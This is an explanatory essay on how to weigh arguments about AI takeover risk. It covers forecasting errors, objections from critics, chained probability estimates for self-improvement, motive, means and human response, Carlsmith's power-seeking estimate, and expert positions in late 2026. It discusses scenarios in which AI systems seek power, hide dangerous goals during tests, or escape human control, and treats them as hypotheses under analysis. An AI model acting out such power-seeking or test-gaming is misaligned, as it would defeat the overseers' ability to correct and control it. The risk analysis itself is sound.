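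The same forecasters also erred by expecting much faster progress on climate technology than occurred. The superforecasters' median prediction was that machines would remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but the true figure was 0.01 million. Across all 38 questions with known answers, individual forecasters were no more accurate than a rule that predicted no change.

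Geoffrey Hinton's most famous mistake was his 2016 forecast that AI would make radiology disappear by 2021. He said hospitals should stop training radiologists. The Observation Deck's *Fool's Expertise* (2026) attributes the error to his not asking what radiologists do, which is much more than reading images.

So people have often underestimated what AI would soon be able to do, and have often been right to doubt that a new ability would quickly replace a profession. Neither record is direct evidence about takeover. The institute found almost no correlation between forecasters' short-term accuracy and their views on long-term risks, so a bad guess about the Olympiad doesn't discredit someone's view of extinction. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* recounts that the organisers hoped discussion would lead the two groups to agree on the dangers, but it didn't.

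### "It is company hype"

The AI researcher Timnit Gebru has called talk of existential risk a diversion by people who invest heavily in AI companies. If warnings come only from people who profit from them, outsiders should be much less worried than insiders. Alexander (2026) argues in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that outsiders are not much less worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, more than half put the chance of human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment at 10 per cent or higher. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was discussing the danger in 2013, before Anthropic or OpenAI existed. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI, he risked losing $2 million in equity by refusing to promise not to criticise the company.

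Alexander counts Hinton among the experts with no ties to a major AI company, but Hinton worked at Google until 2023. The evidence shows only that many of the warnings are sincere, and sincere people can be wrong. Most of the researchers in the survey have probably never tested a model of takeoff.

Bayes's rule also shows how much to discount claims from someone with a stake in the matter. If a company would give the same warning whether or not it was true, the warning is no evidence. A warning that costs the speaker $2 million is better evidence, because someone with serious doubts would probably have kept quiet. Suspicion of hype is therefore a good reason to discount companies' reports of their own acceleration when outsiders can't check them, but not to discount arguments that anyone can check.

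Financial and political interests also distort the views of people who dismiss AI warnings. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) reports that industry insiders and political groups have been promoting the claim that the warnings are a "psyop". Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, isn't worried, and he runs an AI company worth $3 billion.

### "It distracts from present harms"

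Unlike the others, this objection could be entirely correct without making a takeover any less likely. Fire drills take time away from lessons, but that doesn't make a fire any less likely. The objection's premise is about priorities and should be tested separately.

Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the argument from articles by its supporters. In their reconstruction, talk of existential risk has four effects: it increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy, helps companies steer public debate towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws about future AI. Together, these effects supposedly draw attention away from harms such as biased algorithms and misinformation. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone.

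Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT explains that more simply. Executives dominate policy debates in many industries, and tobacco and energy companies usually did so by downplaying risks. In 2024 California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content but vetoed the one aimed at catastrophic risk. Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the argument is largely unsupported, though they concede some trade-offs. For example, removing biased text from training data might do nothing about existential risk.

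Hoes and Gilardi (2025) found similar evidence in an experiment on how people respond to predictions of catastrophe, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. The participants, 10,800 people according to *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, continued to care about bias, misinformation and job losses, and ranked these above the distant dangers.

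People can worry about two problems at once more easily than a regulator can fund work on both or a parliament can find time for both, and the experiment didn't measure funding or parliamentary time. The political examples are also from 2024, and lawmakers have since given much more time to catastrophic risk. So the objection may still be right about a particular budget or bill, if the critic can show what received less money or time as a result.

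Newport makes a different argument about present harm. He thinks companies' belief in superintelligence makes them reckless, and he blames that belief for the OpenAI experiments behind the hacking of Hugging Face, an AI company, in the summer of 2026. People who expect a takeover and people who call it a fairy tale could both accept this argument.

### The same test for alarmed rhetoric

The AI researcher Stuart Russell, who is worried about AI, often recalls that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear power less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction. Alexander once found this persuasive, then noticed that it has the same fault as the coffee argument. One expert's mistake about what is impossible shows only that experts can be wrong, and people have also been right to call things impossible, such as perpetual motion.

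*Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026) quotes the ending of *AI 2027* under the heading "Really? Really?", including the chemical spray that triggers the biological weapons and the drones that hunt the survivors. These details frighten some readers and amuse others, but neither reaction is evidence for or against the scenario. Without them, the premise is that an AI already in charge of factories and weapons could kill people on a huge scale. That premise is much harder to ridicule, and the dispute returns to whether people would give an AI that control.

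Appeals to authority need similar treatment. The Observation Deck complains that the journalist Ezra Klein, interviewing Nvidia's Jensen Huang, kept asking how Huang could disagree with pioneers like Hinton. Hinton's expertise counts for a lot on what neural networks might learn, but the radiology forecast suggests it counts for less on how hospitals, companies or governments will use them. Swoboda and colleagues add that Hinton and LeCun disagree so widely that at least one group of leading experts must be fundamentally wrong.

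Calculating expected deaths can't guide a decision when the probabilities are so small that nobody can tell which claim is likelier. Some people argue that even a tiny chance of extinction outweighs everything else, because a one-in-a-million chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. The same arithmetic works for any claim with large enough stakes, including the claim that slowing AI down might delay a discovery that would save everyone.

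Most prominent worriers don't need that argument. Pinker reports that Alexander has put the chance of extinction between one in five and one in three. *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Hollis Robbins, 2026) quotes Pinker's reply that such figures are "moods with decimal points". It is fair to ask where a figure comes from, but doubts about the figure don't justify treating the probability as zero. People take precautions without proof of harm, as when they move a heater away from the curtains.

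The worst fault on the alarmed side is to treat every observation as confirmation. Some people conclude that a model is dangerous if it misbehaves in a test and that it is hiding something if it behaves well. Good behaviour is weaker evidence when a model may be pretending, but if bad behaviour would raise someone's estimate of the danger, good behaviour has to lower it, at least slightly. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a model has dangerous goals, and that a model with such goals would fail a certain test 30 per cent of the time, while a safe one would fail 5 per cent of the time. A failure then raises the chance of dangerous goals to 60 per cent, and a pass lowers it to about 16 per cent.

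Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain more broadly that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* relies on vague theory, parables and analogies where readers would expect evidence. They have an interest in the matter, since critics say their own work will destroy the world, but readers can check the complaint against the book. Even a good theory may be wrong in ways nobody has noticed. If a theory makes doom 99 per cent likely but has only a 20 per cent chance of being right, and the risk is 5 per cent if it is wrong, the overall risk is about 24 per cent (0.2 × 0.99 + 0.8 × 0.05). That is still a terrible risk, but far from the certainty in the book's title.

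### Responsible scepticism

In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) tries to say what a sceptic can still reasonably believe. He considers three predictions: that AI will soon automate most AI research and speed it up dramatically, that this will quickly produce superintelligence, and that superintelligence will transform the world very soon afterwards. Each prediction covers the direction of a change as well as its speed and scale.

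Williams leans towards what he calls responsible scepticism. A responsible sceptic doesn't dismiss current systems as fancy autocomplete, deny what they can already do, confidently predict that progress is about to stop, or assume that human abilities depend on something mysterious that no machine could reproduce. Williams starts by giving the three predictions low odds, because together they describe the largest and fastest change in history.

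He knows of no decisive argument against the predictions, however, so responsible sceptics have to allow that they may come true. He thinks the best sceptical arguments dispute only speed and scale. Self-improvement may be slower than its proponents expect, superintelligence more uneven and less powerful, and the transformation more gradual, but AI would still develop in the same direction. The forecasting record makes him more cautious about his doubts. He cites the superforecasters' miss on the Olympiad and a scenario Kokotajlo wrote in 2021 about the years to 2026, which has held up surprisingly well.

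Williams's conclusion is persuasive about capability, but his three predictions don't include a takeover. Doubts about an AI's motive, or about whether people would fail to stop it, involve more than speed and scale and need their own evidence.

Williams thinks the possibility that the sceptics are wrong should weigh heavily on collective decisions. How heavily depends on how likely it is and on what would be lost by taking a precaution. Someone who gives a fast takeoff a 10 per cent chance may reasonably oppose halting AI research for a decade, yet still want companies and governments to agree now on what would make them stop.

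## What a rigorous reply has to show

Williams's responsible sceptic doubts that a fast takeoff will happen but accepts that it may, and can still favour precautions. Arguments about takeover often go wrong because people are addressing different questions, each of which needs different evidence: whether takeover is possible, whether it is likely, and whether to do anything about it.

A single path to takeover that is consistent with the known facts is enough to refute the claim that a takeover is impossible, however unlikely the path is. But it is almost no evidence that a takeover is likely. Similarly, a fair coin can land heads 20 times in a row, but the chance is about one in a million.

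A proponent answering someone who calls a takeover improbable needs to give a probability for a stated period and the reasons for that estimate. The critic needs to give a number too, because "improbable" might mean 20 per cent to one person and one in a million to another.

Whether a risk is "not worth acting on" depends on what the precautions cost and how well they work, as well as on the odds. Suppose a town has a 2 per cent chance each year of a flood that would do £50 million of damage, and that pumps would halve the damage. The pumps would save £500,000 a year on average, so they are worth buying at £300,000 a year but not at £1 million. A critic can therefore accept a high probability of takeover and still reject a particular precaution because it costs too much or wouldn't work. Even if the probability is low, a precaution that costs little may still be worth taking.

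### What a proponent has to supply

A proponent first has to explain how the system becomes general. Saying that it improves itself is not enough, because the improvement might stay narrow. The system might become general through transfer, through a new learning method, or by designing a successor. Evidence for one of these routes doesn't support the others. For example, if the system does well at AI research, a capable successor is more likely, but that doesn't show that its coding skill carries over to negotiation.

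The proponent then needs to explain why the system would gain ability so fast. If the reason is self-improvement, they should estimate the strength of the feedback loop, give the source of each input, and show how much the doubtful inputs could change the estimate. If the reason is a sudden jump, they have to explain why no slightly weaker system came first.

The reply also has to show how the system's abilities would let it gain power. A system that breaks into a well-defended network has shown an ability that matters a great deal in a scenario about stolen computing power and much less in one about robot factories. The proponent should list the abilities their own scenario requires and show that the system would have them, along with a motive to use them against people.

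Finally, forecasters should say in advance what would prove them wrong. "Superintelligence is coming soon" gives no date, so no number of uneventful years can disprove it. The AI 2027 team forecasts that a system able to replace a company's research staff will probably arrive in 2027, which can be checked when that year ends. But the forecast applies only if nobody deliberately slows down, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both said they slowed some training. Unless the team says how much slowing would count, it could use that condition to excuse a wrong forecast.

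### What a critic has to supply

A critic has to name the claim that fails and say by how much. "Ideas get harder to find" gives a reason to doubt the speed claim but doesn't show how far off it is. Naam's claim that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger is a much better kind of objection because it gives a figure that evidence can test. Later evidence counts against that figure.

The critic also has to address other routes to the same outcome. Greenblatt and Mallen distinguish a software loop that keeps accelerating on a fixed supply of chips from an outcome it might cause, AI powerful enough to plausibly take over. They often find it more useful to ask whether a developer could build such an AI without first using AI to increase the production of computing power more than tenfold. This could be possible even if the loop doesn't sustain itself, because a burst of progress that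 fades after a year might be enough. Proving that the loop can't sustain itself therefore refutes an indefinite explosion, but the critic still has to show that a temporary burst wouldn't produce AI that powerful.

### Multiplying the six claims

A reader can multiply the probabilities of the six claims in a takeover story if each probability assumes that the earlier claims are true. The next table uses invented numbers for a takeover that follows a fast takeoff before 2040. Both people accept the first claim outright, since AI systems are already very good at mathematics and code.

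| Claim, if those above it are true | Sceptic (illustrative) | Proponent (illustrative) | Proponent ÷ sceptic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow skill | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| Generality | 60% | 90% | 1.5 |
| Speed | 10% | 60% | 6 |
| Motive | 25% | 50% | 2 |
| Means | 50% | 80% | 1.6 |
| Failed response | 40% | 60% | 1.5 |
| All six | 0.3% | 13% | 43 |

The two totals differ by a factor of 43. Speed accounts for a factor of 6, more than any other claim, and the other four disputed claims together account for 7.2. The proponent and the sceptic should therefore spend most of any discussion on the improvement loop. Agreeing about speed would still leave them far apart. With the proponent's figure for speed, the sceptic's total would rise only to 1.8 per cent.

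Each number has a condition attached, which is easy to forget. The sceptic might have put the chance of a failed response at 40 per cent while picturing people with years to react, but that row applies only if the rise takes a year or less. If asked about a rise that fast, the same person might say 70 per cent, which would raise their total from 0.3 to 0.5 per cent.

The error can be much larger when one cause affects several claims. Suppose an AI has to clear six hurdles and somebody gives each a 50 per cent chance. Multiplying gives 1.6 per cent. But suppose they chose 50 per cent because they don't know how easily AI learns new skills. If it learns easily, it clears each hurdle 90 per cent of the time, and if it doesn't, 10 per cent of the time. With even odds between the two, the chance of clearing all six is

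(0.9^6 + 0.1^6) ÷ 2 = 27 per cent

Clearing the first hurdle is strong evidence that AI learns easily, so the chance of clearing the second rises to 82 per cent. If AI clears the second too, the chance of clearing the third is 89 per cent.

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to become the Republican candidate for president, and put his chance of doing so at 2 per cent. Trump won the nomination. *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's view that Silver probably judged the later stages without imagining how getting through the earlier ones would have changed his view of Trump. Yudkowsky's rule that each stage's probability should assume success in the earlier stages is correct whatever happened to Trump. But a single upset doesn't prove that 2 per cent was wrong, since one in 50 candidates with that chance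 should win.

### Adding up several routes

A takeover could also follow a slow rise in ability, so the sceptic and the proponent each need a second calculation. Suppose both keep their figures for generality and motive. The sceptic now puts means at 80 per cent and the proponent puts it at 90, because people have years to hand over power. For failed response, the sceptic's figure is 10 per cent and the proponent's is 30, because people also have years to react.

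| Takeover (illustrative) | Sceptic | Proponent |
|---|---|---|
| After a fast takeoff | 0.3% | 13% |
| After a slow rise | 1.1% | 4.9% |
| Either | 1.4% | 18% |
| Either, if a fast takeoff proved impossible | 1.2% | 12% |

Most of the sceptic's risk estimate comes from the slow rise, which the first calculation left out. A critic who completely refuted the speed claim would lower the proponent's total by only a third, because the proponent would still expect general AI to arrive, just more slowly, and would still see a fair chance of its taking control.

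The chances in the two rows can be added because a rise can't be both fast and slow. But many routes to general ability overlap, so adding their chances gives too high a total. Suppose transfer has a 10 per cent chance of producing general ability, a new learning method has 10 per cent, and a successor designed by an AI researcher has 40 per cent. These add up to 60 per cent. If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one works is 51 per cent (1 − 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.6). If the first two could work only where the third would work anyway, it is 40 per cent.

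Long lists of routes also invite the opposite error to Silver's. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* points out that slight overestimates add up. Someone who lists ten separate routes and gives each 5 per cent, when 1 per cent would be right, arrives at 50 per cent instead of 10. People are more likely to say that there are many routes than to write out the sum, so nobody can check the total.

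### Carlsmith's estimate and two opposite criticisms

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated the chance that power-seeking AI would by 2070 cause an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential. He multiplied the probabilities of six premises, which differ from the six claims above because he did not assume a fast takeoff. Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave his own numbers in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*.

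| Premise, if those above it are true | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| People can afford to build highly capable AI that plans and understands the uses of power | 65% | 85% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 100% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% | 90% |
| Some systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 95% |
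| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 95% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 100% |
| All six | 5% | 69% |

Soares objects that splitting an argument into stages biases the answer downwards. People like to look reasonably uncertain about each stage, so they choose numbers near 50 per cent, and their product tends towards 1 in 2^n for n stages. That is 1.6 per cent for six stages and 12.5 per cent for three.

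Carlsmith anticipated part of this, warning that readers may fail to imagine the earlier premises coming true and calling the total a lower bound because a catastrophe could happen even if some premises were false. Carlsmith also tried a version with three premises, which again gave about 5 per cent. This is only weak reassurance, because Carlsmith was already used to thinking in terms of the six.

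Soares's own numbers are a better test. He got 77 per cent from the three premises and 69 per cent from the six, so the extra stages lowered his answer only slightly. The number of stages therefore can't explain most of the gap between 5 and 69 per cent. Two premises, the difficulty of building safe systems and the growth from serious damage to total loss of control, account for a factor of 5.3 in that 13-fold gap. Soares and Carlsmith really disagree about both. On the second, Soares thinks few systems would be able to do a trillion dollars of damage without also being able to kill everyone. Carlsmith thinks the world might still respond in time to a disaster on that scale, but calls that far from certain.

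Soares also showed how the same method can make survival look unlikely. If humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem, and a research culture that takes the problem seriously, then chances of 50, 75 and 60 per cent for these conditions give a 22.5 per cent chance of survival. Carlsmith replied that people might survive without all three. Carlsmith had admitted that the original calculation had the same fault, though there it biased the result in the opposite direction. Carlsmith also argued that multiplying is appropriate when a claim really does require many things to happen, such as a prediction that someone will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark is eating them.

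The philosopher David Thorstad makes nearly the opposite complaint about such arguments. *Against the singularity hypothesis* contends that the case for explosive self-improvement rests on growth assumptions that its defenders haven't supported well enough. According to an online *Summary* of the paper, Thorstad considers such growth an extraordinary claim that deserves very low credence without extraordinary evidence. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad also disputes mathematical results used to support the claim about motive. More power would help almost any agent get what it wants, but it doesn't follow that the agent will try to take power from everyone else.

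Thorstad's complaint about weak support applies to Carlsmith's estimate too, even though Thorstad was writing about explosive growth, which the estimate doesn't require. The 65 per cent for the first premise is a personal forecast that Carlsmith's report doesn't defend, and Carlsmith admits to not having thought very much about the last premise. The estimate ranges from about 1 per cent with low values for all six premises to about 40 per cent with high values. Only better evidence for the premises would answer Thorstad's objection, though more careful multiplication would be enough to answer Soares.

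A critic who demands extraordinary evidence should say how much would be enough. To reach even odds, someone who starts by giving an intelligence explosion a 0.1 per cent chance needs evidence that is about 1,000 times as likely if the explosion is going to happen as if it isn't. If only the explosion itself could provide such evidence, nobody could meet the critic's standard in time to act.

In a May 2022 note, Carlsmith raised the estimate to more than 10 per cent but gave no new figures for the premises, so a reader can't tell what changed. The report is still a good model for finding where two people disagree, but it is a poor source for an estimate to quote.

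### Where informed people stood in late 2026

Paul Christiano, a member of the OpenAI Foundation's board, argued for years that AI progress would be gradual. In November 2026, speaking as a private citizen, he warned that AI might take over within a year. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Christiano changed his view because of hundreds of mathematical results from AI systems and METR's findings about Anthropic.

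The headline figure is more precise than what he said. In the transcript, which Patel published as *Paul Christiano* (2026), he calls the danger "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" over the next year. This is a rough estimate that would also fit a risk of 6 per cent. He also gave "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if companies do not slow down.

He gave the one-third on the assumption of no slowing, while the 10 per cent seems to allow for some, so dividing the 10 per cent by the one-third may not give his estimate of how often a superintelligence would take over (about 30 per cent of the time). He said the risk would be significantly more than 10 per cent if developers went full speed ahead without precautions that slowed them much. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) reports a figure for three years that also depends on companies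 failing to take proactive steps.

Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind and Daniel Kokotajlo discussed the chance of an intelligence explosion in Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). In the introduction, Patel says Erdil puts the probability of AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 at around 20 per cent, and Kokotajlo puts it at more than 50 per cent. In the conversation, Erdil said 10 to 20 per cent over the next three years, to late 2029. They mainly disagree about whether better AI can keep speeding up research if the supply of chips is fixed. Erdil doesn't think the evidence justifies high confidence that it can.

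Evidence four times as likely with an explosion as without one would move someone from 20 per cent to 50, so these positions are closer than they sound. Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed that either number calls for a serious plan. Erdil still thinks it is too early to pause, which shows that a probability alone can't settle what to do. Patel had introduced Kokotajlo as believing that AI would probably kill everyone within a few years. Kokotajlo corrected him, saying that people would probably lose control in a couple of years unless somebody substantially slowed the companies down.

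Dates cause similar confusion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, separates six things a forecast might refer to:

- an AI system with particular abilities
- an effect on the physical world
- the point after which human decisions no longer matter
- AI research running without people
- a visible takeover
- everyone's death

Mowshowitz puts the chance of fully automated AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent, and considers losing control of the future that year realistic but unlikely. Quoting the first figure as the chance of losing control would greatly overstate the danger.

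These forecasters all follow the subject closely and mostly know one another's arguments. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed a broader group for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, speaking to 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly dismissed the idea of recursive self-improvement. Yet 16 of the interviews included doubts about explosive growth, usually because of limits on computing power or data. Researchers at the leading companies tended to see a clear path to automated research, while academics more often expected major obstacles.

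The study explains why people disagree better than it shows how many hold each view. The team invited 182 people and found ten of the 25 participants through personal contacts and recommendations, and an AI model sorted the answers into some of the categories. Academics said talk of an intelligence explosion could damage a career, while company researchers said their employers encouraged such talk. Each group therefore has social as well as technical reasons for its view.

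The interviewers also asked what evidence would change people's minds. Some wanted to see 10,000 lines of correct code or a tenfold gain in researchers' productivity, and one mentioned a time horizon of 40 hours. On METR's November 2026 figures, that horizon was roughly two months away if the trend held. Interviewing the same 25 people again would show whether they change their minds when these milestones pass or choose new milestones.

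### Observations that would separate the positions

A test is useful only if the two sides expect different results. Proponents and sceptics both expect AI to write more code next year, so seeing it happen should barely change either side's view. Suppose instead that a result has a 60 per cent chance if the loop can sustain itself and a 10 per cent chance if it can't. That test is worth running because it could count against either side. Someone who thought it 20 per cent likely that the loop can sustain itself would move to 60 per cent after seeing the result, or to 10 per cent after not seeing it. Someone who started at 50 per cent would move to 86 or 31 per cent.

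The next table gives five candidates for the dispute about speed.

| Observation | If better AI can replace more chips | If chips are the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Chip supply nears its limit | Progress keeps accelerating | Progress slows |
| Researchers get computing budgets at random | Those with small budgets still find many improvements | Improvements depend heavily on the budget |
| Developers scale up methods found on small models | Most methods still work | Many fail |
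| Universities and Chinese companies remain short of chips | They keep producing important algorithms | They contribute less and less |
| Researchers combine old and new data with old and new algorithms | Much of the gain comes from algorithms | Less clear, because AI may also improve data |

*Evidence that would update me towards a software-only fast takeoff*, posted on LessWrong in January 2026, grades such evidence by strength. Its author would count continued acceleration after chip supplies run short and important contributions from people with little computing power as strong evidence. A company keeping up with better-equipped rivals through talent would be medium-strength evidence. Large gains from automated coding would be weaker evidence, because the ability to choose good experiments is likely to be the main limit once coding is fully automated. The author expects some evidence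 within a year and reasonably decisive evidence by 2030.

A commenter on the post doubted that early results could settle much. If AI matches human researchers and no explosion follows, the commenter argued, that shows only that this level of ability is not enough, and the next level might be. This is a fair reason to lower the probability of an explosion only gradually after each such result. But if proponents never lower it, evidence can no longer test their claim.

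Outsiders could run the experiments with small models now, but testing whether methods work at full size takes a full-size training run. Only a few companies can afford one, and they have a stake in the answer. The LessWrong post therefore calls for laws that require companies to publish more of this evidence. The five observations could change someone's mind about how fast a system might gain general ability, but none of them would reveal whether it wanted control.

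### A weak and a strong reply to the same dismissal

After Patel predicted superintelligence by 2030, a reader named Jim asked whether he had a real job in which he used AI every day. Jim did, and wrote that "this is not what I am seeing at all". As it stands, this is a dismissal, because Jim doesn't say which step in Patel's argument fails. A weak reply might go like this:

> People said the same before AI won gold at the Mathematical Olympiad. Christiano and Hinton know far more about this than you do, and they're worried. Progress is exponential, so by the time you notice it at work, it will be too late.

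A stronger one would be longer:

> You're probably right about your own work. Epoch AI gave six leading models tasks from its own office, and none met the standard it expects of its staff. I agree if you mean that these systems couldn't run a company today, but if you mean that they won't be able to soon, I think you may be judging them by the wrong job. They are much better at the parts of AI research where a computer can score the results, and they could help build a successor that learns work like yours, though I'm not certain they will. Published figures from mid-2026 put the improvement loop at a little over half the strength it needs to keep accelerating, and later ones put it closer. I'd put the chance of a fast takeoff before 2030 at 25 per cent. I'd make that much lower if a research team kept the same chips for a year, received every new model, and didn't speed up. Even a fast takeoff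 wouldn't show that the system would want control or be able to take it. Which of these steps do you think fails?

The weak reply contains some truth, since forecasters did underestimate AI at the Olympiad. But the person giving it never finds out what Jim is claiming, and asks him to trust experts who disagree with other experts. The last sentence of the reply treats Jim's failure to see any change as a reason for alarm, so nothing he saw at work could count in his favour.

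Someone giving the strong reply accepts Jim's observation and identifies the premise it might support, that if AI does ordinary jobs poorly today, it will still do them poorly in a few years. They then explain how that premise could be false, give a probability that Jim can dispute, and name a result that would lower that probability. They also separate the claim about speed from the claims about motive and means, so Jim can accept one without feeling that he has accepted them all.

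Jim could strengthen his argument in the same way. He might say that his firm has adopted every new model for two years and that the models' test scores have risen sharply, but that the time to finish a typical job has fallen by only 5 per cent. That would be evidence that gains on tests aren't becoming gains in ordinary work, and the proponent would have to explain why the next model should be different.
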